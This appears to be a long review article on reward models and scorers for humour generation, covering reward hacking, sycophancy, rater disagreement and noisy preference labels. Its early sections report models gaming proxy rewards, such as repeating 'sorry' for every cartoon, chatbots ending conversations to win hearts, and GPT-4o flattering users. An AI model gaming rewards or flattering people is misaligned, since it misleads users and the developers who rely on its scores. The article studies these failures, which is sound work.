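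Small training steps hardly changed the generator, but larger ones made it write the same caption for all 44 cartoons, where it had previously written a different one for each. One version produced the word "sorry" 44 times in a row and another repeated "myth". The scorer rated these outputs above the model's earlier, normal captions. Contestants don't submit captions like these, so the scorer had no examples from which to learn that they aren't funny.

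Lange also asked 46 people to rank captions for 20 cartoons, including captions from a trained version of the model that had not collapsed. They preferred the human caption to the trained model's 79% of the time, and liked the trained model's captions no better than those it wrote before reinforcement learning. The scorer had rated the trained model's captions above human ones about 60% of the time. The human captions in the survey came from the top tenth of each contest, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the scorer was still a very poor guide to people's preferences.

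Larson wanted a chatbot to be funny in ordinary conversation. The reward depended on how likely a second language model, playing the audience, was to respond with laughter. In a test on 500 conversations, adding "Haha!" to the chatbot's reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by nearly 600. Laughter from the other speaker also raised the chatbot's reward, even though the chatbot had done nothing to earn it. The prediction isn't absurd, since people do sometimes laugh because others are laughing, but it is useless as a measure of wit. Larson found these loopholes by looking for them, and there was no sign that the chatbot had learned to exploit them.

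An LLM judge can fail in a similar way. In a 2025 blog experiment that Larson cites, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 rating them. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. When the experimenter added originality to the criteria, Qwen wrote absurd stories instead, often with a bonus joke at the end. GPT-4.1 rated these highly, but the experimenter did not find them funny. This is one person's opinion of a few jokes, but it agrees with the caption study, in which GPT-4 Turbo greatly overrated Claude's captions.

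### When the votes reward the wrong thing

In those cases, the scorer mispredicted what people like. A scorer can also predict people's reactions correctly and still steer a generator towards bad outputs.

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, six open models each completed 10,000 joke setups five times, and the study's r/Jokes scorer picked the best of the five punchlines. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real log votes. Stereotyped and toxic jokes tended to score higher, by an amount that depends on the measure:

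| Measure | Stereotyped jokes | Toxic jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the r/Jokes score, average of six models | up to 7% | about 6% |
| Rise in the r/Jokes score, individual models | up to 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Share an LLM judge called "hilarious" | 81%, against 69% without stereotypes | 83% to 91%, against about 62% of non-toxic jokes |

The abstract of *Engagement Undermines Safety* reports a rise of 10% to 21% in humour scores, which appears to describe the most affected models rather than the average.

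The setups came from Reddit jokes that a classifier had flagged as stereotyped, with the punchlines removed and any openly stereotyped setups left out, so they were not typical. More than half of the new punchlines were stereotyped, and that share would probably be lower for ordinary setups. The scores show that the scorer tends to favour stereotyped jokes, but because they come only from the winning punchlines, they don't show how many more of these jokes a filter would let through than random choice would.

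The scorer's preferences may accurately reflect the taste of r/Jokes. In a smaller test with satirical headlines written by three language models, the headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes more often than those they did not find funny, for all three models. The difference was largest for GPT-4, at 20.5% compared with 9.1%. This is weak evidence because, judging by the percentages, there were probably fewer than 100 headlines per model. The toxicity figures for headlines are weaker still, because the LLM used to detect toxicity also flagged more than 80% of the original, serious headlines.

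*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test by Meta of training on people's reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji, or "love" reaction, to a message, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on a million messages to predict these reactions, and it was very good at comparing versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of love reactions from real users.

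They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted love. The method repeatedly generated four candidates, selected the best and updated the model. A single best-of-4 selection moves the output by only 0.64 nats, but this training went on for about 10,000 steps, with a penalty to limit the drift. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the results were:

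| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. The trained models therefore learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

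The training achieved its aim of increasing love reactions, which rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, but the love score was a flawed target. Han and colleagues say that it mainly measures positive tone, is poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and sometimes penalises the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week later. That correlation doesn't show that making a chatbot more effusive would keep people using it.

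OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's account involves several changes, though people often cite this simply as a case of a model trained on thumbs-up ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

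OpenAI describes this as an early assessment and gives no measurements, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

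### Loss of variety

A scorer rates one joke at a time, and its score doesn't depend on how many similar jokes the generator has already written. If the scorer never changes, the surest way to get a high score is to find the joke it rates highest and repeat it. In the extreme case, Lange's model wrote a single caption for 44 cartoons. A model that could see the cartoons also collapsed, though less completely, with the share of distinct captions for a cartoon falling from 76% to 32%. Outputs can also become less varied without a collapse. In one of Lange's stable runs, a measure of vocabulary diversity fell from 0.17 to 0.11.

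The best-known example is ChatGPT's tendency in 2023 to repeat the same 25 jokes. Training on human preferences may have caused this, but the test that found the repetition only counted jokes and did not compare versions of the model before and after such training. Many of the 25 were probably also common on the web, so the model could have learned them by imitation.

Scorers can add to the problem by giving familiar jokes higher scores. Lange looked at ten pairs of captions where the scorer disagreed most with human ratings. In five of them, the scorer rated a generic caption above one that depended on a detail of the drawing. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", but the scorer gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a stock line about skin treatment. These were the scorer's worst errors, so they don't show how often this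 happens. But a generic line can fit many cartoons, and training against such a scorer would push the generator towards using it for all of them.

Selection has the same effect, but more weakly. For example, the captions chosen from Mistral-7B's 50 candidates were more alike than the unselected ones. This matters little to someone who needs one lighthouse joke, but it matters to a website that publishes a new joke every day, because readers would soon tire of the same pun about a lighthouse's ups and downs.

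Surface variety is fairly easy to protect. A filter can remove near-copies or limit how many jokes of one type it keeps. Larson gave the chatbot less reward for reusing words from its earlier replies, and a measure of variety in its three-word phrases stayed close to 0.77 throughout the final round of training. Such measures would miss a generator that tells the same joke in new words.

### What countermeasures cost

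Most of the fixes that researchers have measured either leave part of the problem in place or damage something useful.

| Countermeasure | What it achieved | What it cost or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove laughter from the text the judge reads (Larson) | "Haha!", "lol" and six similar cues lost almost all their effect | Three emoji and "xD" still raised the reward |
| Train the scorer to reject nonsense (Lange) | It told nonsense from real captions 99.9% of the time in training | Accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and 44 repetitions of "sorry" still beat normal captions |
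| Tell the generator not to be offensive (*Engagement Undermines Safety*) | Stereotyped jokes fell from 61% to 52% in one model and from 61% to 44% in another | Toxic jokes fell by two percentage points or less |
| Reduce the weight on love reactions (Han and colleagues) | Helpfulness fell by 4% instead of 16% | Love reactions rose by 9.7% instead of 28% |
| Penalise divergence from the original generator (Gao and colleagues) | The generator stopped changing earlier | True quality at any given divergence did not measurably improve |
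| Correct for length in direct preference training (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*) | The trade-off between divergence and quality changed | Overoptimisation remained and may have got worse |

Lange's fix probably failed because it used one score both to reject nonsense and to rank real jokes. The nonsense captions all had a humour score of zero, and learning to score them low compressed the scores of the best human captions into a narrow range where the scorer could no longer tell them apart. A separate check for nonsense, applied before the scorer, would not affect the ranking of real jokes. It can still reject good jokes, as Larson's fluency check did when it was combined with the surprise measure.

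A separate filter for offensive jokes is an obvious addition, but the number of jokes it removed would depend heavily on the detector. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, a specialised classifier labelled 71% of the generated jokes toxic, while an LLM labelled only 35% toxic. Neither figure measures how many readers would object to the jokes.

The divergence penalty, a standard part of reinforcement learning for language models, reduces the reward as the generator moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that it affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still worthwhile when training has passed the point where true quality peaks, but it can't make the scorer more accurate.

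New labels can help the scorer judge the odd texts that optimisation has begun to produce. People judge the generator's latest output, and researchers retrain the scorer on those judgements. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new scorer, would add *β* × *d* × ln *k* to the true score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that every round behaves like the first. Each round also needs a new set of human judgements. Old Reddit votes can't supply these, because Reddit users never saw the new jokes.

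Even a reward without obvious loopholes may teach a generator little about humour. Larson's final training run used the reward that ignored laughter from both speakers, and the chatbot's overall score improved clearly. Conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000, but this may mostly reflect cleaner formatting, since a conversation scored zero if even one reply contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or text between asterisks. The humour part of the score rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeats with new conversations also fell short, with rises of 0.009 and just under 0.015. No people rated the conversations, so it's unknown whether anyone would find the trained chatbot funnier.

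## What does a label mean when people disagree about what is funny?

When two people rate the same joke differently, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have misread it. A training label usually combines many ratings into one number or verdict, which hides both kinds of difference. Adding more votes tends to average out mistakes, but it doesn't remove differences in taste.

### Shared quality, taste and noise

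A simple model treats each rating of a joke as a sum:

rating = shared quality + personal taste + noise

Shared quality is the average rating a joke would get from the whole audience. Personal taste is the difference between that average and one person's settled opinion. Noise is anything that would change if the same person rated the joke again, such as a passing mood or a misclick.

Suppose, for illustration, that shared quality accounts for 20% of the variance in ratings, personal taste for 40% and noise for 40%. Two people's ratings of the same jokes would then have a correlation of only 0.2, because only the shared quality is common to both. If one person rated the jokes twice, the correlation would be 0.6, because that person's taste would also be the same both times.

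Averaging over many people works well. In the mean of 100 ratings, taste and noise mostly cancel, leaving an error variance of (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 100, or 0.008. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from shared quality:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008) = 0.96

A hundred raters therefore measure the audience's overall opinion almost perfectly. But even exact knowledge of every joke's shared quality would predict one person's ratings poorly, with a correlation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The table shows how well different kinds of knowledge predict one person's ratings. Its last column assumes normal distributions and randomly chosen pairs of jokes.

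| What the scorer knows | Correlation with one reader's ratings | Pairs ranked as that reader rates them |
|---|---|---|
| One other person's ratings | 0.20 | 56% |
| The average of 10 other people | 0.38 | 62% |
| The average of 100 other people | 0.44 | 64% |
| Shared quality, exactly | 0.45 | 65% |
| Shared quality and this reader's taste | 0.77 | 78% |

Going from 10 raters to 100 adds two percentage points, and going to a million would add less than one more point. Knowing the reader's own taste would add 13 points. More votes improve the estimate of the average but don't reduce the differences between people's tastes.

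### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose 60% of readers prefer joke A to joke B and 40% prefer B. A scorer has to give one answer for the pair. Its best answer is A, which will match a new reader's choice 60% of the time, and more data or computing power can't improve on that. For a set of pairs, the best possible accuracy is the average size of the majority. If five pairs split 90–10, 80–20, 70–30, 60–40 and 50–50, that average is 70%.

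The ceiling is higher if each test label records the majority choice of several readers. For the pair that splits 60–40, it rises like this:

| What the test label records | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reader's choice | 60% |
| The majority of 5 readers | 68% |
| The majority of 25 readers | 85% |
| The majority of 101 readers | 98% |

Readers are divided to the same degree in every row, so a scorer that is 98% accurate on majority labels may still disappoint 40% of readers.

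Two randomly chosen readers agree about this pair only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a scorer that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. A model can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with one another, although papers sometimes treat the agreement between people as the upper limit.

A published accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how evenly the raters split. Tikhonov and Ivanov's scorer predicted 64% of the paid raters' choices. If raters typically split 65–35 on a pair in that dataset, the scorer was nearly as accurate as possible, but if they split 90–10, it missed most of what it could have learned.

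### Majority, mean and Borda count

Disagreement also makes it less clear which joke is better. Suppose 60% of people rate joke A at +2 and 40% rate it at −2, while everyone rates joke B at +0.5. A wins a vote between the two by 60 to 40. But A's mean rating is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so B has the higher mean.

Either rule can be right, depending on where the joke is used. A may be the better choice on a website where readers scroll past jokes they dislike, but B is safer in a wedding speech, where 40% of the guests would hate A. Reddit's vote score follows another rule, which depends on how much people must like a joke before they upvote it. Everyone upvotes B if they upvote anything they rate above 0, but nobody does if they upvote only jokes they rate above 1.

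A scorer trained on comparisons also follows a voting rule, even if its developers never chose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who is rating. It proves that a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on pooled comparisons from a mixed population ranks texts by Borda count. A text's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other texts.

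Training adjusts the scores until each text's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A text with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of total wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give every text any score, which a real scorer only approximates.

Adding a third joke, C, which everyone rates at 0, shows how the rule can overturn a majority:

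| Joke | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda count | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.5 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

When the training data contains only jokes A and B, A ranks first. Adding joke C puts B first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores would then imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. How a scorer ranks two jokes can therefore depend on which other jokes were in its training data.

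The Borda count agrees with the mean in this example, but not always. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two give the same order if opinions vary around each text's average independently and in the same way. They can differ when some texts divide people more than others do. In a simulation, half the population valued the top fifth of the options at twice their average value and the other half valued them at zero. These options had the highest mean values, but the trained model closely followed the Borda count, which puts them near the middle.

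Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Someone who adores A and someone who barely prefers it each give it one win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because of this, no training method can always rank options by how much people like them on average using comparisons alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention these grants less, even though the few who need them would benefit greatly. Similarly, a joke that a tenth of readers love could lose to one that the rest slightly prefer.

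They also tested the effect of mixing two kinds of raters, using Anthropic's data on chatbot answers, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A scorer trained only on the harmlessness choices rated the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness choices. Training on both sets gave 25%, a compromise that didn't match either group's preferences.

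Voters can also manipulate a Borda count by lying. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins with 60%. Such lying seems unlikely on a joke site, where few voters would know or care how someone later trains a scorer.

When pairs are made from Reddit scores, Reddit has already combined people's opinions by adding up their votes. A scorer trained on these pairs therefore learns to rank jokes by net votes.

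### How much people disagree about jokes

In the 1990s the GroupLens project collected ratings of jokes posted in an online humour newsgroup. The researchers compared 500 pairs of users, found fairly high correlations between their ratings and concluded that people generally agree about jokes. Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001) object in *Eigentaste* that 75% of the jokes received the lowest rating, which raised the correlations. Readers agreed that most of the jokes weren't funny, but this is weak evidence that they agreed about the rest.

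The objection matters for filtering too. A large batch of generated jokes also contains many duds, and people probably agree about most of those. They are likely to agree much less about the few good ones, so a single scorer should be better at removing the worst jokes than at choosing the best.

Goldberg and colleagues built Jester, a website that recommended jokes to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes. Visitors rated each joke by clicking on a bar that registered about 200 levels. By 2001 Jester had about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 people. *Jester 1* (kidzik, 2011) describes a later version of the data, with over 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes from 73,421 people.

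Every visitor first rated the same small set of jokes, ten in the later version of the site. Goldberg and colleagues subtracted each joke's average rating to remove shared quality, then looked for patterns in what was left. Two patterns accounted for half of the remaining variance, compared with only about a fifth if people's ratings of ten jokes were unrelated to one another. Much of the disagreement is therefore predictable. Someone who likes one joke more than most people do will tend to like certain others more as well.

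Not all of this reflects taste in jokes. One pattern may be that some people rate everything highly. Goldberg and colleagues also chose the jokes that everyone rated partly because their ratings varied a lot and were correlated, so other jokes might show weaker patterns.

In the SemEval-2021 competition, each text had 20 raters, five from each of four age groups. They agreed far less about how funny a joke was (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.124) than about whether a text was a joke at all. Meaney and colleagues found that raters also agreed much more about how offensive a text was (an alpha of 0.518) than about how funny it was.

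For ratings like these, alpha is roughly the share of the variance that raters have in common. Shared quality would then account for about 12% of the variance in funniness ratings, and taste and noise for the other 88%. Other figures from the competition give a similar estimate. Within a typical joke, the variance of the ratings was 1.79. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), which describes one of the entries, reports that the jokes' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.56. After correcting for chance error in those averages, the shared part is about 11%.

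An alpha of 0.124 means that individual raters agree only weakly. Each joke had about 18 funniness ratings, though, and their average has a reliability of about 0.7, which is good enough to train on. More raters would make the average more reliable.

### Predicting ratings and controversy

SemEval-2021 also shows how well a model could predict this shared quality. One task was to predict each joke's average rating, and the best system had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.50. Predicting the overall average for every joke would give an error of about 0.56. A perfect judge of shared quality would still have an error of about 0.32, because an average of 18 ratings contains some chance error. The best system closed only about a quarter of the gap between 0.56 and 0.32, and disagreement among the raters can't explain the rest. Newer models might do better.

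Another task was to predict which jokes people would disagree about. Meaney and colleagues called a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings was above the median, 1.79. The reported scores imply that about 45% of the test jokes were controversial, so labeling every joke "not controversial" would have been right about 55% of the time. The top-ranked of 36 teams was right only 49% of the time.

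The winning system came first because the ranking used F1, which gives no credit for correctly labelling a joke as not controversial. Calling every joke controversial would have given an accuracy of 45.4% and an F1 of 0.624. Five of the listed teams have exactly these scores, and the winner's F1 was only 0.630. The third-placed team used a simple rule, calling a joke controversial if its predicted funniness was at least 3. Meaney and colleagues calculated that even with the true average ratings, such a rule would have been right at most 58% of the time.

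The labels were too poor to establish whether anything in a joke's text shows that it will divide people. A variance calculated from about 18 ratings is imprecise, and the cutoff was the median, which many jokes were close to. A new group of raters would probably have moved many of them to the other side. A fair test would need many more ratings per joke, or would have to be limited to jokes that were clearly divisive or clearly not.

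### Age, gender and offence

Some of the disagreement is related to who the raters are, but the average differences between groups are small. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same ratings, which came from 1,821 people in the United States. Men gave a higher average funniness rating than women in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. People aged 26 to 40 gave the highest ratings. Those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to choose "I don't get it", an option for texts that raters recognised as jokes but did not understand. On a set of jokes from Reddit, women chose it 7.4% of the time and men 5.8%.

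The groups differed more clearly in their reactions to offence. Overall, people found offensive jokes slightly less funny (a correlation of −0.13). This link was stronger among women, increasing with age, and almost absent among men unless they felt personally offended. For example, women gave 1.3 for funniness and men 2.0 to a joke that began "I help blind kids", followed by an explanation that "blind" was the verb. This joke isn't typical, because it comes from a group of texts chosen for large differences in how offensive men and women found them.

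Such differences matter when a crowd consists mostly of one group, as Reddit's does. A scorer trained on a mostly male crowd may give passing scores to jokes that many women find offensive and unfunny. But a reader's age and gender would not predict their taste well, since people of the same age and gender also disagree a great deal.

### How scorers do where raters disagree

The tests so far involved scorers trained on humour data, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied general-purpose scorers and many kinds of writing. It used 50 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 compared each of ten pairs. In total, 2,296 people made 31,250 judgements. Raters often disagreed about which response was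 better, and for some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. None of the three agreed closely with people:

| Kind of score | Number of models | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How probable a language model finds the response | 56 | 0.36 |
| Reward model's score | 6 | 0.33 |
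| LLM judge's rating | 4 | 0.31 |

The correlations were much lower for responses that divided the raters. For example, the score from Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.37 across all 750 responses, but only 0.19 across the 123 on which raters disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that scorers match human judgement less well when people's preferences differ. They suggest this is because developers train scorers mostly on examples where people agree.

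That may be true, but some of the drop would occur even if the scorers were equally good on every response. When raters use the whole scale from 1 to 5 for a response, its average must be near 3. The most divisive responses therefore have similar averages, so a scorer has little variation to predict. If the averages in this group were half as spread out as in the full set, a correlation of 0.37 would fall to about 0.2 for this reason alone. The same problem affects their finding that correlations fall among responses of similar quality.

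Whatever the cause, the finding shows that a scorer is a weak predictor of the average rating of divisive texts. This causes harm when developers treat small differences in score as meaningful. If two responses are about equally popular, but with different people, a reward model will still score one higher, and training will push the generator towards it.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for claiming that different language models give strikingly similar responses. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the original paper's evidence doesn't establish this, partly because it includes no human responses for comparison. They criticize the claim about similarity, not the human ratings.

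### Samples of taste or a shared standard?

Tikhonov and Ivanov view humour labels as samples from a spread of preferences. As evidence, they note that agreement is limited even in careful studies, such as one dataset of puns with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of about 0.49, and that different groups consistently prefer different jokes. On this view, a pair of jokes that splits voters 60–40 should be labelled with that split. Recording only the winner loses information about the audience, and another crowd could give the same joke the opposite label.

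The Jester patterns support this position because they show that people differ from the average in partly consistent ways. The Reddit-trained scorer's failure on other audiences also supports it.

The opposing view is that people agree enough about what is funny for a single score to be useful. The SemEval ratings support this view, because about 18 raters were enough to give a fairly reliable average. The scorer trained on paid raters also beat chance with all three audiences. The former *New Yorker* cartoon editor could not have predicted the crowd's favourite captions so well if the crowd's ranking were arbitrary.

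A weak shared standard can also help a lot when there are many jokes to choose from. If shared quality accounts for only 12% of the variance, its correlation with one reader's ratings is about 0.35. A perfect scorer of shared quality choosing from 50 jokes would still improve that reader's rating by 0.35 × 2.25, or about 0.8 standard deviations, by the earlier formula for best-of-*n* selection. This assumes that the 50 jokes differ in quality as much as the SemEval jokes did. Real scorers are far from perfect, so the gain would be smaller, but it would not require any information about the reader.

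Both positions can therefore be right. The practical dispute is over how much of the other 88% of the variance is taste rather than noise. If it is mostly noise, a single scorer for everyone could come close to the best possible result, but if it is mostly taste, models that represent disagreement could do much better. The SemEval figures can't settle this, because they don't include repeat ratings of the same joke by the same person. Asking a few hundred people to rate the same jokes again after a month would give a good estimate. Ratings that stayed the same would count as taste, and those that changed would mostly be noise.

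## How can training handle noisy labels and differing tastes?

When 20 out of 100 readers vote against a joke that the other 80 liked, developers will want to cancel those votes out if they suspect mistakes, but will want the scorer to learn from them if they suspect a difference in taste. The votes rarely show which is the case, so every training method involves a guess.

### Repeated labels and reliable raters

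The least risky way to reduce noise is to ask several people about the same pair and take the majority. This works as long as raters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each rater picks the wrong joke 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But labeling one pair five times takes as many labels as labeling five pairs once. Dropping pairs with nearly equal vote scores requires no extra labels. This assumes that close results are the most likely to be wrong, but it also discards many pairs on which readers really differ.

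Some raters are more careful than others, and in 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rate without knowing the right answers. They demonstrated it on anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The calculation starts from the majority answers and counts how often each rater departs from them. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who depart less, and repeats both steps until the results settle. For a choice between two jokes, a rater who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). That is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one rater with 90% accuracy can outvote five with 60%.

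Reddit doesn't reveal who cast each vote, so this method can't clean up scores from r/Jokes. It suits paid raters better, but it assumes every pair has a right answer. A rater with unusual taste disagrees with the majority, just as a careless one does. If that rater agrees with the consensus only 40% of the time, their weight is −0.41, so their votes count in reverse.

### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

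Even without knowing who voted, developers can correct for an overall error rate. They assume that every label has the same chance, *e*, of being the reverse of the true one. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the corrected loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − *e*) × loss − *e* × reversed loss] ÷ (1 − 2*e*)

Here "loss" is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the label as recorded, and "reversed loss" is what it would be with the opposite label. In the earlier example, where a scorer gives two jokes 1.2 and 0.4, these are 0.37 and 1.17 for a label that favours the first joke. With *e* = 0.2, the corrected loss for that label is

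(0.8 × 0.37 − 0.2 × 1.17) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.10

With the opposite label, the loss is about 1.44. If the first joke really is better, 80% of labels will produce a loss of 0.10 and 20% a loss of 1.44, which averages to 0.37, the same as for a clean label. At *e* = 0.5, where a label is as likely to be wrong as right, the formula divides by zero.

The correction is right only on average. For any single label, the corrected loss keeps falling, eventually far below zero, as the scorer raises the recorded winner's score further above the loser's. A large model that can memorise its training pairs may therefore become more and more certain of every recorded winner, including the wrong ones.

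The correction causes a more serious problem when the "flips" are really a minority's taste. Suppose 80% of readers prefer joke A, 20% prefer joke B, and nobody makes a mistake. If *q* is the share of labels favouring A, the corrected loss pushes the scorer towards a probability of (*q* − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*). With *e* = 0.2, that is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 100%, so the scorer learns to predict that everyone prefers A. With the same *e*, a 70–30 split becomes 83–17.

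### How much noise there is, and what helps

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), includes noise estimates for five public datasets. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | What the labels record | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Votes on Reddit comments | 47.8% |
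| HH-RLHF | People's choices between chatbot answers | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model's ratings of answers | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People's ratings of answers | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety labels from people and a language model | 1.4% |

Nobody rechecked the flagged labels, and the 48% figure for SHP can't be a rate of random error. If 48% of the labels were random flips, even a perfect scorer would match only 52% of them, but Stanford's smaller SteamSHP model matches at least 67% in every forum. Many of the flags probably reflect differences in taste. Others may arise because Pan and colleagues use labels for single texts, so a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled.

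Random flips also do less harm than one might expect. At a flip rate of 20%, a joke that 80% of readers prefer still wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. With enough data and the same flip rate for every pair, flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, and a filter mainly needs the order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when half of the labels were random, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

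This may be why the flip-corrected loss often helps so little. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the WorldPM team) tested it by best-of-20 selection. GPT-5 compared each selected answer with the generator's default answer, and the table shows how often the selected answer won. The first two rows average over tests with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels deliberately reversed. The other two rows are from tests with no added flips.

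| Generator and data | Plain loss | Flip-corrected loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue and summaries | 75.5% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, dialogue and summaries | 63.9% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 68.9% | 63.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, UltraFeedback | 54.3% | 63.9% | 64.6% |

The new loss in the last column is

new loss = −log [(exp(gap) + *a*) ÷ (exp(gap) + 1)], with *a* = *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

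where the gap is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. It nearly ignores labels that the scorer confidently disagrees with. If the recorded winner scores 4 points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes the two scores with a strength of 0.98, while the new loss, with *e* = 0.2, pushes with a strength of only 0.05. But Wang and colleagues derive it by assuming that without noise everyone would prefer the same answer. For jokes, the labels it ignores may come from readers with unusual taste.

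Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, leaves out labels that clash with those of similar texts. After they flipped 20% of the labels in the three datasets with the fewest flags, it explained 31% of the variance in HelpSteer (compared with 9% for plain training), 46% in UltraFeedback (compared with 40%) and 77% in PKU-SafeRLHF (compared with 64%). An older loss correction gained at most three percentage points on any of them. SelectiveRM depends on similar texts deserving similar ratings, which is doubtful for jokes. Two jokes can share nearly every word, yet only one may have a punchline that works.

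Label flips that follow a pattern are harder to handle than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a test in which flips depended on answer length and created a bias towards short answers. When at least 20% of labels were flipped this way, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than plain training. Errors in Reddit votes also follow patterns. For example, jokes posted at a quiet hour have an advantage. Pairing jokes carefully to remove such errors is therefore safer than relying on a corrected loss.

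### Training on the split

Standard preference training assumes that everyone has the same taste and keeps only the majority's choice, as *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) points out. The simplest alternative is to train on vote shares. If a share *p* of raters prefer joke A, then

loss = −*p* × log P(A beats B) − (1 − *p*) × log P(B beats A)

If voters prefer A to B by 60–40, this loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher than B, because the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is then 60%. If the label records only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the scorer may learn as wide a gap for a narrow win as for a lopsided one.

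*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with vote shares on chatbot answers that had several ratings each. On one dataset, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a second test (57.1% against 59.3%). On another dataset, vote shares did slightly better on both tests. Vote shares had a clearer advantage in predicted probabilities, which tended to be more accurate. This is useful when someone wants to know how divided an audience will be.

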